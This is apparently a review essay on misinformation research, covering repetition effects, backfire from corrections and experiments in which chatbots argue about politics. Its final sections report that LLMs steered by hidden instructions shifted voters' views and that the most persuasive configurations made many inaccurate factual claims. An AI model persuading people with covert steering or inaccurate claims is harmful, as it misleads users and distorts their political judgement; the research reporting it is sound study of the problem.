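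### Analytical thinking and partisanship

Researchers usually measure analytical thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test requires no knowledge of the news, so it measures willingness to stop and check an answer rather than how informed someone is.

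Theories of motivated reasoning suggest that people who reason well might use that skill to defend their own side. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, tested this against a simpler explanation, that people believe fake news because they don't stop to think. In two studies with 3,446 online workers, they found that people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling fake headlines from real ones, and they found no evidence that analytical thinking made motivated reasoning worse. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond "fake news"*, a follow-up with 1,973 Americans, which added headlines that were slanted rather than false.

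Sultan and colleagues, using a larger data set, also found that analytical people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. However, participants were more inclined to answer "true" when a headline suited their politics, and this inclination was stronger among analytical people. The two findings are compatible because the ability to tell true from false and the inclination to answer "true" are separate measures, as these invented figures show.

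| Headlines accepted as true (invented) | Less analytical person | More analytical person |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits their politics | 70% | 85% |
| False, suits their politics | 50% | 40% |
| True, doesn't suit their politics | 60% | 65% |
| False, doesn't suit their politics | 40% | 20% |

In this example, the more analytical person separates true from false by 45 percentage points, and the less analytical person by 20. Politics shifts the more analytical person's answers by 20 points and the other's by 10, but the more analytical person still accepts fewer of the falsehoods that flatter their own side. The real estimates also suggest that analytical people accept fewer such falsehoods despite being more partisan in their judgements, because the improvement in telling true from false that went with analytical thinking was several times as large as the extra partisan bias.

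The extra bias was small, and Sultan and colleagues advise caution about it. Several large studies have not found it, and the related idea of motivated numeracy, which concerns skill with numbers, is also disputed.

People may believe headlines that suit their politics without reasoning in bad faith. The APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) describes research in which conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse held for liberal sources. Each group found its own side's sources more credible, and a Bayesian who trusted those sources more would also believe them more. Sultan and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that people have seen more of the headlines that suit their politics. Familiarity had by far the largest estimate in their analysis.

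### Repetition and facts that people know

Statements seem truer to people who have seen them before, whether or not they are true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are, then later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The difference between their judgments of repeated and new statements measures how much one earlier exposure changed belief.

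*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repeating a claim had a small effect, raising its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.17 for news headlines, and the effect persisted, at 0.25, when more than a week passed between the two encounters with the claim.

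Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a falsehood made it more believable even to people who knew better. For decades researchers had assumed that repetition had this effect only on claims people were unsure about. On that view, hearing twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth should not sway someone who knows that it is the Pacific. The paper's two experiments included falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts. The researchers identified what participants knew partly from how often other people could recall each fact and partly by quizzing the participants themselves.

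A later study with a very similar design shows how large such an effect can be. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) gave Duke University students falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Among the students who first rated the statements for interest, the shares judged true were as follows:

| Type of falsehood | New | Repeated | Rise |
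|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a fact that students probably knew | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| Contradicts a fact that students probably didn't know | 55% | 67% | 12 points |

Students believed fewer of the falsehoods that contradicted well-known facts, so knowledge helped. But repetition raised belief by nearly the same amount for both kinds of falsehood. With about 50 students in this condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, such as a 10-point rise versus a 12-point rise, but not complete immunity to repetition.

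The first row is also a weak test of knowledge, because only 58% of an earlier sample could recall the average fact in it. Brashier and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which each student took a quiz at the end. Repetition raised a falsehood's rating from 2.66 to 2.95 on a six-point scale when the student got the fact right on the quiz, and from 3.93 to 4.07 when the student didn't. Because the experiment itself may have changed the quiz answers, Lisa Fazio measured knowledge beforehand in a 2020 study, and passages quoted by Ethical Psychology report the same result.

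Being clever doesn't seem to help either. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, by De keersmaecker and colleagues, reports that the illusory truth effect hardly depends on cognitive ability or thinking style. Holding the opposite opinion doesn't seem to prevent the effect either, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) reports.

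### How strong knowledge has to be

These results led to a dispute about what happens in the mind. One model puts knowledge first: people search their memory, and ease matters only if the search fails. The other puts ease first: people search their memory only if the statement doesn't already feel true. Let K be the chance that a person recalls the relevant fact and F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true". If neither happens, they guess. The chance of accepting a known falsehood is then:

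- knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)/2]
- ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K)/2

If K is 0.9 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2, acceptance rises only from 5.5% to 6% when knowledge comes first, but from 14.5% to 24% when ease comes first. The models' predictions therefore differ most for falsehoods that people are nearly certain to recognise.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) showed that the 2015 data don't establish whether the ease-first or the knowledge-first model is correct, though they had seemed to favour the ease-first model. The original knowledge-first model included the assumption that people recall a fact as readily when they read a false version of it as when they read the true one. Once Shechter and Klauer dropped that assumption and fixed a technical fault, both models explained seven earlier data sets about equally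 well.

They then ran a more discriminating test, in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and glaring falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the glaring ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, a helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not detectably reduce the effect of repetition. Strong knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect, but seeing a relevant fact just beforehand may not be enough.

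Some of the apparent protection could come from the way researchers measure belief. Fazio et al. (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that repetition affects all claims equally, but that a true-or-false question can't detect a small rise in belief when nearly everyone answers "false". Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), and showed participants absurd statements five times. Average ratings rose from −43.6 to −41.2. Participants still considered the statements clearly false, so the change probably had no practical importance.

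About half of the 232 participants in that experiment showed the effect, and 28% rated the repeated statements as less true than the new ones. Chance alone would produce some of these negative scores, because each average came from only eight statements, so they are not clear evidence of backfire. Lacassagne and colleagues found that this group's average score was significantly negative, but that was bound to happen because they had selected people with negative scores.

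### Putting knowledge to use

Knowledge protects people much better if they use it when they first see a claim. Brashier and colleagues asked some students to rate how true each statement was, instead of how interesting, when they first read it. For these students, repetition no longer raised belief in falsehoods that contradicted facts they knew. Repeated falsehoods averaged 2.32 on the six-point scale and new ones 2.44. Repetition still raised belief where they lacked the knowledge, from 3.87 to 4.02. Neither knowledge nor thinking about accuracy helped much without the other.

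The benefit for known facts was still there two days later. Ye and colleagues, however, describe it as fading after about two days. Across the studies they reviewed, judging a claim's truth early cut the effect of repetition from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.10. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) found a similar benefit with news headlines in two experiments with 575 people.

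In a study that Nadia Brashier described in Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), she and her colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy and, in a second experiment, kept reminding them about it. Repetition still swayed participants, and analytical thinkers responded to the money no better than anyone else. Older adults may need less prompting. In experiments from Brashier's doctoral dissertation (2018), repetition swayed them only when they lacked the relevant knowledge, whereas young adults fell for falsehoods that they had the knowledge to reject.

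## Experiments on whether persuasion backfires with informed people

Reports that persuasion can move people away from the position being argued go back at least to 1944, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues noticed "boomerangs" among people who resented political messages. Guess and Coppock, who trace this history, treat a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper as the standard demonstration. Students who favoured or opposed the death penalty read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and both sides said afterwards that their views had become more extreme. But the researchers relied on the students' own impressions of how their views had changed. Many later studies measured opinions before and after, and did not find the same polarisation.

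This early work did not examine well-informed people separately. In the 2000s, political scientists studying motivated reasoning began to test whether knowledge makes the problem worse.

### Knowledgeable students and polarisation

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, who also took a 17-question test of general political knowledge. In one task, students rated the strength of four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. In another, they chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each labelled with the organisation behind it. Both tasks came with instructions to be even-handed.

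The most knowledgeable third were the least even-handed. They rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer reading arguments against it, and came up with more objections to them. When they could choose what to read, 70–75% of the arguments they picked came from groups that agreed with them.

Taber and Lodge measured polarisation with the slope that relates students' attitudes after a task to their attitudes before it. A slope of 1 means the differences between students stayed the same. With a slope of 1.27, two students who started 40 points apart on a 100-point scale would end about 51 points apart.

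| Task and issue | Slope, least knowledgeable third | Slope, most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments, affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Rating arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 |

Knowledgeable students polarised in all four cases, although the two gun control results are significant only at the lenient 10% level. Each group had about 40 students, so the individual comparisons are imprecise. In the first row, the least knowledgeable students also polarised significantly, and the gap between the groups is smaller than its standard error. Taber and Lodge report that direct tests of the interaction support the overall pattern.

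Even so, this kind of polarisation does not establish backfire, because the students saw arguments on both sides and no comparison group went without arguments. Suppose that four arguments for gun control move a supporter 3 points towards it, and four arguments against move the same person 1 point back. The supporter ends up 2 points more extreme, even though both sets of arguments moved them in the intended direction. In the choosing task, students could also become more extreme because they read mostly their own side's case. The experiments are good evidence that knowledgeable people judge unwelcome arguments more harshly, but they can't show whether a single unwelcome argument would have strengthened those people's original views.

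### Corrections that seemed to backfire

In Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. A randomly chosen half read versions that also contained a correction.

The first experiment, in 2005, had 130 participants and tested a correction to the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who didn't receive the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who did. In a second round in 2006, with 197 participants, the share of conservatives who believed that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue was 36% without a correction and 67% with one.

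The first of these large differences came from 33 conservatives and the second from 60. If the two conditions were about equal in size, the margin of error on the first difference is about 32 points either way, as large as the difference. The second difference is more certain, at 31 points with a margin of about 24.

The other results from 2006 did not show backfire. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives may have come to care less about the issue, or that the new wording left less room for argument. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked with centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, which indicates resistance rather than backfire.

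Nyhan and Reifler's paper is often cited as evidence that corrections can backfire, but it doesn't support the idea that informed people are especially prone to this. Participants took a five-question test of political knowledge, and their scores did not significantly change how they responded to any of the corrections. Students who scored higher were also less likely to believe the false claims about Iraq in the first place. However, the experiments included so few conservatives that they could have detected only a very large difference between more and less informed participants.

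Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) provide stronger evidence about knowledge in *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*. In March 2011 they showed 948 members of an online panel an article about Sarah Palin's claim that President Obama's health plan would create a "death panel" to decide who deserved care. Half of the participants also read, in a final paragraph, that non-partisan experts had found the claim to be wrong. Before reading the article, all participants rated Palin from 0 to 100 and had 30 seconds to answer each of five questions about politics, such as how long a senator's term lasts.

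Nyhan and colleagues had predicted that knowledgeable people who liked Palin would be the most resistant, and their results went further than that:

| | Low knowledge (one correct answer) | High knowledge (four correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold towards Palin | No significant change | Belief in death panels fell (ratings of 0–28) |
| Very warm towards Palin | Belief fell (also among people with neutral feelings) | Belief rose (ratings of 79–100) |

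Strong opposition to the health law followed a similar pattern. This is the kind of evidence required to support the common view's third claim, because the study had a comparison group, measured knowledge, and found movement away from the message. But it doesn't show that corrections backfire with informed people in general, since this one worked with informed people who disliked Palin.

The backfire finding also depends on a small part of the sample. Only 19% of participants, or about 180 people, answered four or five questions correctly. The average rating of Palin was 35, and even Republicans gave her only 54, so few of those 180 can have rated her 79 or higher. Nyhan and colleagues estimated the effect for knowledgeable people who felt warmly toward Palin from a single model of the whole sample. The model assumed that the correction's effect changes steadily with knowledge and warmth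 toward Palin, so the estimate depends partly on how everyone else responded. The questions measured general political knowledge, not knowledge of the health bill.

### Larger tests

Researchers who looked for backfire in larger samples and on more issues have seldom found it. According to Guess and Coppock, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's design and found backfire in only one. Even if none of the 36 corrections had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant backfire result by chance. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments on political falsehoods, including some from Donald Trump. Explanations reduced belief in the falsehoods, and no group ended up believing them more than before.

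Guess and Coppock's own three experiments covered gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people who had given their opinions in an earlier survey saw information for or against an increase, or no information. The table uses the corrected estimates from *Errata*, a later note on the paper. Positive numbers mean people became more favourable.

| Earlier opinion of a higher minimum wage | Effect of information in favour | Effect of information against |
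|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| In between | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| In favour | +0.35 | −0.48 |

Each group moved further toward unwelcome information than toward welcome information, perhaps because it had more room to move in that direction. If unwelcome information had backfired, opponents would have a negative number in the first column and supporters a positive one in the second.

The death penalty experiment had 686 participants and resembled the 1979 study. According to the corrected estimates, replacing two studies against the death penalty with two in favour would raise support by 0.68 points among its supporters and 0.23 points among its opponents. The gun control experiment had a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people and took place soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, but it is less informative about backfire because the information hardly changed attitudes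 in either direction. The average attitude score was −0.03 without information, 0.06 after information in favour of gun control and 0.00 after information against it, each with a standard error of 0.04.

In his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues more generally that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. This can be hard to notice in everyday life because they still disagree afterward. If one group moves from 30 to 35 and another from 70 to 75, both have been persuaded, but they are still 40 points apart. Guess and Coppock's experiments support the shared direction more strongly than the similar amounts, as the death penalty estimates show.

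These results don't rule out backfire in smaller groups. Guess and Coppock also divided participants by how extreme and consistent their attitudes were, how important they found the issue, and their party and ideology, but not by knowledge. The average of +0.77 among minimum wage opponents would be possible even if the best-informed fifth had moved 0.5 points away from the information in favour, as long as the other four-fifths had moved about 1.1 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average in the right direction can't prove that nobody backfired, although an average in the wrong direction would prove that some people did.

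Some reports of backfire have also held up. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 study in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccines less likely to say they intended to vaccinate. A 2015 study replicated the result. But the result is about intentions, and the effect was found among people with a particular attitude to vaccines, not a particular level of knowledge.

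### Skill with numbers

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a related idea, motivated numeracy, which holds that people who are good with numbers use this skill selectively to defend their political group's beliefs. In their experiment, they asked people to draw a conclusion from a small table that is easy to misread. In an invented example, crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned carrying handguns and in 80 of 100 cities that didn't. The table favours the cities without a ban, because crime fell in 80% of them and in only 67% of the cities with one. Someone who compares only 200 with 80 might conclude that the ban works.

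Some participants saw a table of figures presented as results of a gun ban, and others saw one presented as results of a skin cream. People with better number skills read the skin cream table more accurately. With the gun table, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers was widest among the most numerate.

Later studies have not supported the claim that numeracy makes this bias worse. Persson and colleagues did not find the pattern in a preregistered replication in 2021, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample in 2023. The original result concerned how people read a table, not whether the table changed their opinions, so it did not show backfire. Numeracy also differs from knowledge of politics or gun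 policy.

Surveys have also found that people with high scores on reasoning tests are the most divided over questions such as climate change. This doesn't show that persuasion backfires, because attentive people could also become divided by hearing and accepting more of their own side's messages, as Zaller's model suggests.

### Measurement errors that look like backfire

Random error can make an effective correction look harmful, especially in a small group. Suppose a correction really lowers belief by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a study compares 20 people who saw the correction with 20 who didn't. The corrected group would show higher average belief than the other group about one time in five. If averaging several questions reduced the standard deviation to 0.9, this would happen about one time in seven. A researcher who examines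 many small groups will therefore probably find some in which the correction appears to backfire.

*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who argued that most studies that found backfire measured belief with a single question, and that participants may also have guessed a study's aim and answered accordingly. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 experiment in which a correction of vaccine myths had seemed to backfire, this time with several questions for each outcome, and did not find the effect.

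The limits of a scale can also make persuasion appear to backfire, because people who start at the top can only stay there or move down. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports an experiment before the 2025 Canadian election in which voters rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Among Mark Carney's supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the ratings of those who began below 100 rose by an average of 5.4 points, while the ratings of those who began at 100 fell by an average of 1.2 points. The fall was statistically significant before, but not after, adjusting for the number of tests.

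The most committed voters said they were less likely to vote after talking to a chatbot on their own side, but the chatbot may not have caused the drop, since people who start at 100 can only stay there or fall. Lin and colleagues attribute similar falls in their Polish experiment to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

Suppose some supporters' real likelihood of voting is 97, and each time they answer, they are equally likely to say 94 or 100. If a researcher selects those who first said 100, their second answers will average 97, a fall of 3 points even without a chatbot. If a chatbot raised their real likelihood by 2 points, the researcher would still record a fall of 1 point.

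A randomly assigned comparison group solves this problem, because people in it who started at 100 also tend to fall. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters who started at 100 ended 0.8 points higher after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to a pro-Harris one. Harris supporters who started at 100 ended 0.5 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one.

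The same artefact could make well-informed people seem harder to persuade, if more of them start at the top of the scale. Suppose everyone who starts below the maximum of 100 rises by 5 points and everyone who starts at 100 falls by 1. If 70% of informed people and 30% of uninformed people start at 100, the average change is +0.8 points for the informed and +3.2 for the uninformed, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from where people started.

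### Disliking the persuader

People can also resent an attempt to persuade them. According to reactance theory in psychology, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion want to defend that freedom. Reactance could in principle make persuasion backfire, but researchers often measure the resentment without measuring whether opinions change.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied this with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach from a campaign with a different position on it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation. The table shows how each feature changed average ratings on seven-point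 scales.

| Rating | Persuasive rather than informational (US / UK) | AI rather than human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Threatening to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |

People disliked both persuasive outreach and AI outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the reaction to an AI that tries to persuade to be stronger than the sum of these two effects. They did not find this in either country, and in the UK the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

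These results are not evidence that persuasion backfired, because nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot or read an argument, and the experiment did not measure opinions on the issue. People can also think poorly of a persuader and still move towards its position, as in the earlier minimum-wage example. Resentment would reduce people's exposure to persuasion if it led them to avoid conversations with campaign chatbots, but the use of AI made no significant difference to how willing they were to take part.

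Dislike of the messenger doesn't easily explain the earlier backfire results either. In their 2006 experiments, Nyhan and Reifler attributed the same articles to either the New York Times or Fox News, and the label did not significantly change how people responded to the corrections. They note that changing the title at the top of the page may have been too subtle to matter. *Processing political misinformation* cites research by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that corrections of rumours about health care worked better when they came from Republicans, an unexpected source.

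Neither of these AI studies tested whether persuasion backfires with knowledgeable people in particular. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch examined whether reactions varied with avoidance of political conversations, feelings towards opponents and worries about AI, but not with knowledge. When Lin and colleagues explored which Canadian and Polish voters their chatbots persuaded most, they considered education and political interest but did not test what people knew.

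## Experiments with AI that argues about politics

In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions more than a typical campaign advertisement does. It is much less clear whether knowledgeable people are harder to persuade, because researchers have usually analysed education, interest in politics or news habits rather than what people know.

Three large projects provide most of the evidence. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in US, Canadian and Polish elections, and for or against a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with Americans on four policy topics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues in the UK.

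| Study | Measures closest to being informed | Political knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Education, political interest, political involvement, everyday use of AI | Not among the characteristics analysed |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Political interest, breadth of news use, familiarity with LLMs | Not among the characteristics analysed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Education, confidence in one's opinion | Recorded as a score from 0 to 1, but the supplement lists no analysis of persuasion by that score |

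### Candidates and a ballot measure

In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after talking to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. In Canada and Poland, the conversation focused on the policy issue that the participant had named as most important. The Massachusetts experiment concerned a 2024 ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances.

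| Contest | People in the experiment | Difference between opposing chatbots, 0 to 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential election | About 2,100 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without extreme views | 193 of 501 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

These figures compare people who talked to one chatbot with people who talked to the opposing one, so they are larger than persuasion effects measured against a group that received no message. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people about half as far, or roughly 1.4 points in the US, 5 in Canada and Poland, and 11 in Massachusetts.

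People with strong views on the psychedelics measure also moved towards the opposing view, on average. Compared with a control group, the 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure, and the 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it.

### The claim that less informed voters moved most

According to Scientific American, less informed people were the most persuadable in these experiments. The article gives no figures for this claim and does not explain how participants' knowledge was assessed.

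Lin and colleagues' supplement does not test the claim, but it describes an exploratory search for moderators in Canada and Poland that used a machine-learning method called a causal forest. The method repeatedly splits participants into groups by characteristics such as age or income to separate people who moved a lot from people who moved little. A characteristic ranks as important if many splits use it, especially early ones.

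In the forest model for Canada, trust in AI ranked first among 19 characteristics, and people who trusted AI more shifted their views more. In Poland, age ranked first, and older people shifted their views less.

The rankings don't show that knowledge is irrelevant either. Forests of this kind tend to favour characteristics with many possible values, such as age in years, over those with few, such as level of education. The top characteristic also differed between the two countries. Anyone using these data to compare informed and uninformed voters would also have to deal with the ceiling problem described earlier.

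Referees raised related concerns in their reports, which the journal published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One asked for breakdowns by age, education and ethnicity, to clarify whether some groups are more susceptible. Another noted that people may hold especially firm opinions on the issues they consider most important. People may also know most about those issues. If so, the 10-point differences in Canada and Poland arose on subjects where many participants were relatively well informed, although importance is only a rough guide to knowledge.

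### Steered and unsteered chatbots

Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because they named their moderators before collecting the data. Their 1,523 participants each considered one proposal on gun control, one on immigration, one on policing and one on taxes. For each proposal, chance assigned the participant to one of six conditions:

- a model that leaned conservative on the topic, with hidden instructions to argue the conservative side
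- a model that leaned liberal on the topic, with hidden instructions to argue the liberal side
- a conservative-leaning model with instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally
- a liberal-leaning model with the same neutral instructions
- a model that presented both sides
- no conversation.

The first two conditions are "steered" and the next two are "unsteered". Conversations lasted three minutes, after which participants chose "support" or "oppose".

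Steering raised the share of people who ended up on the model's side by 10.6 percentage points compared with unsteered conversations. Unsteered models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. A model's political leaning therefore seems to matter little in a short conversation unless someone tells the model to argue for a side.

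The results for moderators are given as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. Models steered to be conservative multiplied the odds of taking the conservative side by 2.16, and models steered to be liberal multiplied them by 0.65. The odds were therefore about 3.3 times as high with the conservative models as with the liberal ones.

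The next table shows how this pull changes for someone one standard deviation above average on each characteristic. A value below 1 means these people moved less. The last row instead compares conversations in which the model argued against the participant's party with those in which it did not.

| Characteristic | Unsteered models (95% interval) | Steered models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Political interest | 1.23 (1.01 to 1.49) | 0.76 (0.58 to 1.00) |
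| Breadth of news use | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.29) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.15) |
| Familiarity with LLMs | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.24) | 0.94 (0.69 to 1.27) |
| Trust in LLMs | 0.97 (0.81 to 1.17) | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.55) |
| Belief that LLMs are neutral | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.99) | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.63) |
| Model argues against own party | 0.55 (0.31 to 0.97) | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.92) |

None of these twelve results remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People with more political interest moved further than less interested people with unsteered models, but less far with steered ones. The unsteered result is especially hard to accept because those models had no overall effect, so it would mean that interested people moved slightly towards the model's side and uninterested people moved slightly away from it. Aldahoul and colleagues treat both results for interest as noise.

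#### What the null results exclude

The steered results are useful evidence against the idea that informed people aren't swayed, at least when news use or political interest is the measure of being informed. If people one standard deviation above average in news use were unaffected, the value in the table would be about 0.30, because 3.3 × 0.30 is roughly 1, which means no effect. The lower end of the interval is 0.69 for news use and 0.58 for political interest.

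The same results are weak evidence on whether less informed people move somewhat more. At the lower end of the interval for news use, the odds ratio would be 3.3 × 0.69, or 2.3, for people one standard deviation above average, and 3.3 / 0.69, or 4.8, for people one standard deviation below. Because odds ratios multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, which are about 0.8 and 1.6. People who follow little news could therefore have moved almost twice as far as people who follow a lot, and the experiment might still have produced this null result. At the upper end of the interval, those who follow more news would have moved about a quarter further.

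Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that persuasion was not confined to politically unsophisticated people. This is fair if sophistication means political interest and news use. But neither measures knowledge, and people report their news habits inaccurately, which tends to hide real differences.

#### People from the other party

Only one moderator remained significant after correction, in an analysis that pooled steered and unsteered conversations. People moved less towards the model's side when it argued against their own party (odds ratio 0.51, interval 0.31 to 0.83). This differs from backfire, in which they would have moved away from the model's side. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no such difference, and their pilot study had pointed the other way, so they say the result needs replication.

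Other experiments found the largest effects among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Lin and colleagues report that their US chatbots mostly changed candidate preferences among supporters of the other candidate. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

Differences in how the studies measured opinion may explain much of this conflict. On a 0 to 100 scale, an opponent who goes from 5 to 20 has moved 15 points, while a supporter who starts at 95 can move up only 5. If the only answers are "support" and "oppose", the same opponent still answers "oppose", and the study records no change. Party is also an imperfect guide to opinion, since many Democrats and Republicans disagree with their party on particular proposals.

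### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues collected the largest body of evidence on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three studies with 76,977 participants, people rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. Comparison groups had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation. About 40% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

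The researchers also randomly assigned each LLM one of eight strategies. LLMs told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for LLMs told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies popular among campaigners, moral reframing (connecting a position to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (beginning with careful listening), did worse than simply telling the LLM to be as persuasive as possible.

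The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts, the difference between opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

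A chatbot that persuades by supplying facts should have less effect on people who already know them. Suppose it makes 25 claims about drug prices, and an informed listener already knows 15 of them while an uninformed listener knows 2. The informed listener hears 10 new claims and the uninformed listener hears 23. If each new claim shifted a listener's opinion by 0.3 points, the informed listener would move 3 points and the uninformed one 6.9. This is only an illustration, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing persuasion strategies, not listeners.

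The gap between well-informed and poorly informed listeners would close if the chatbot chose facts that neither knew. LLMs instructed to use information were told to focus on new information that the user was unlikely to be aware of. An LLM can search a vast store of studies and statistics and find 25 unfamiliar facts for all but the few people who know a subject extremely well. General political knowledge, such as knowing who the vice president is, would help even less than knowledge of the subject in recognising these facts.

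#### The cost in accuracy

Some of these claims are false, which is another reason topic knowledge could matter. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second LLM with web search check the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The second LLM rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when instructed to use information, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

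Combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods raised the average effect to 15.9 points. These conversations contained about 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

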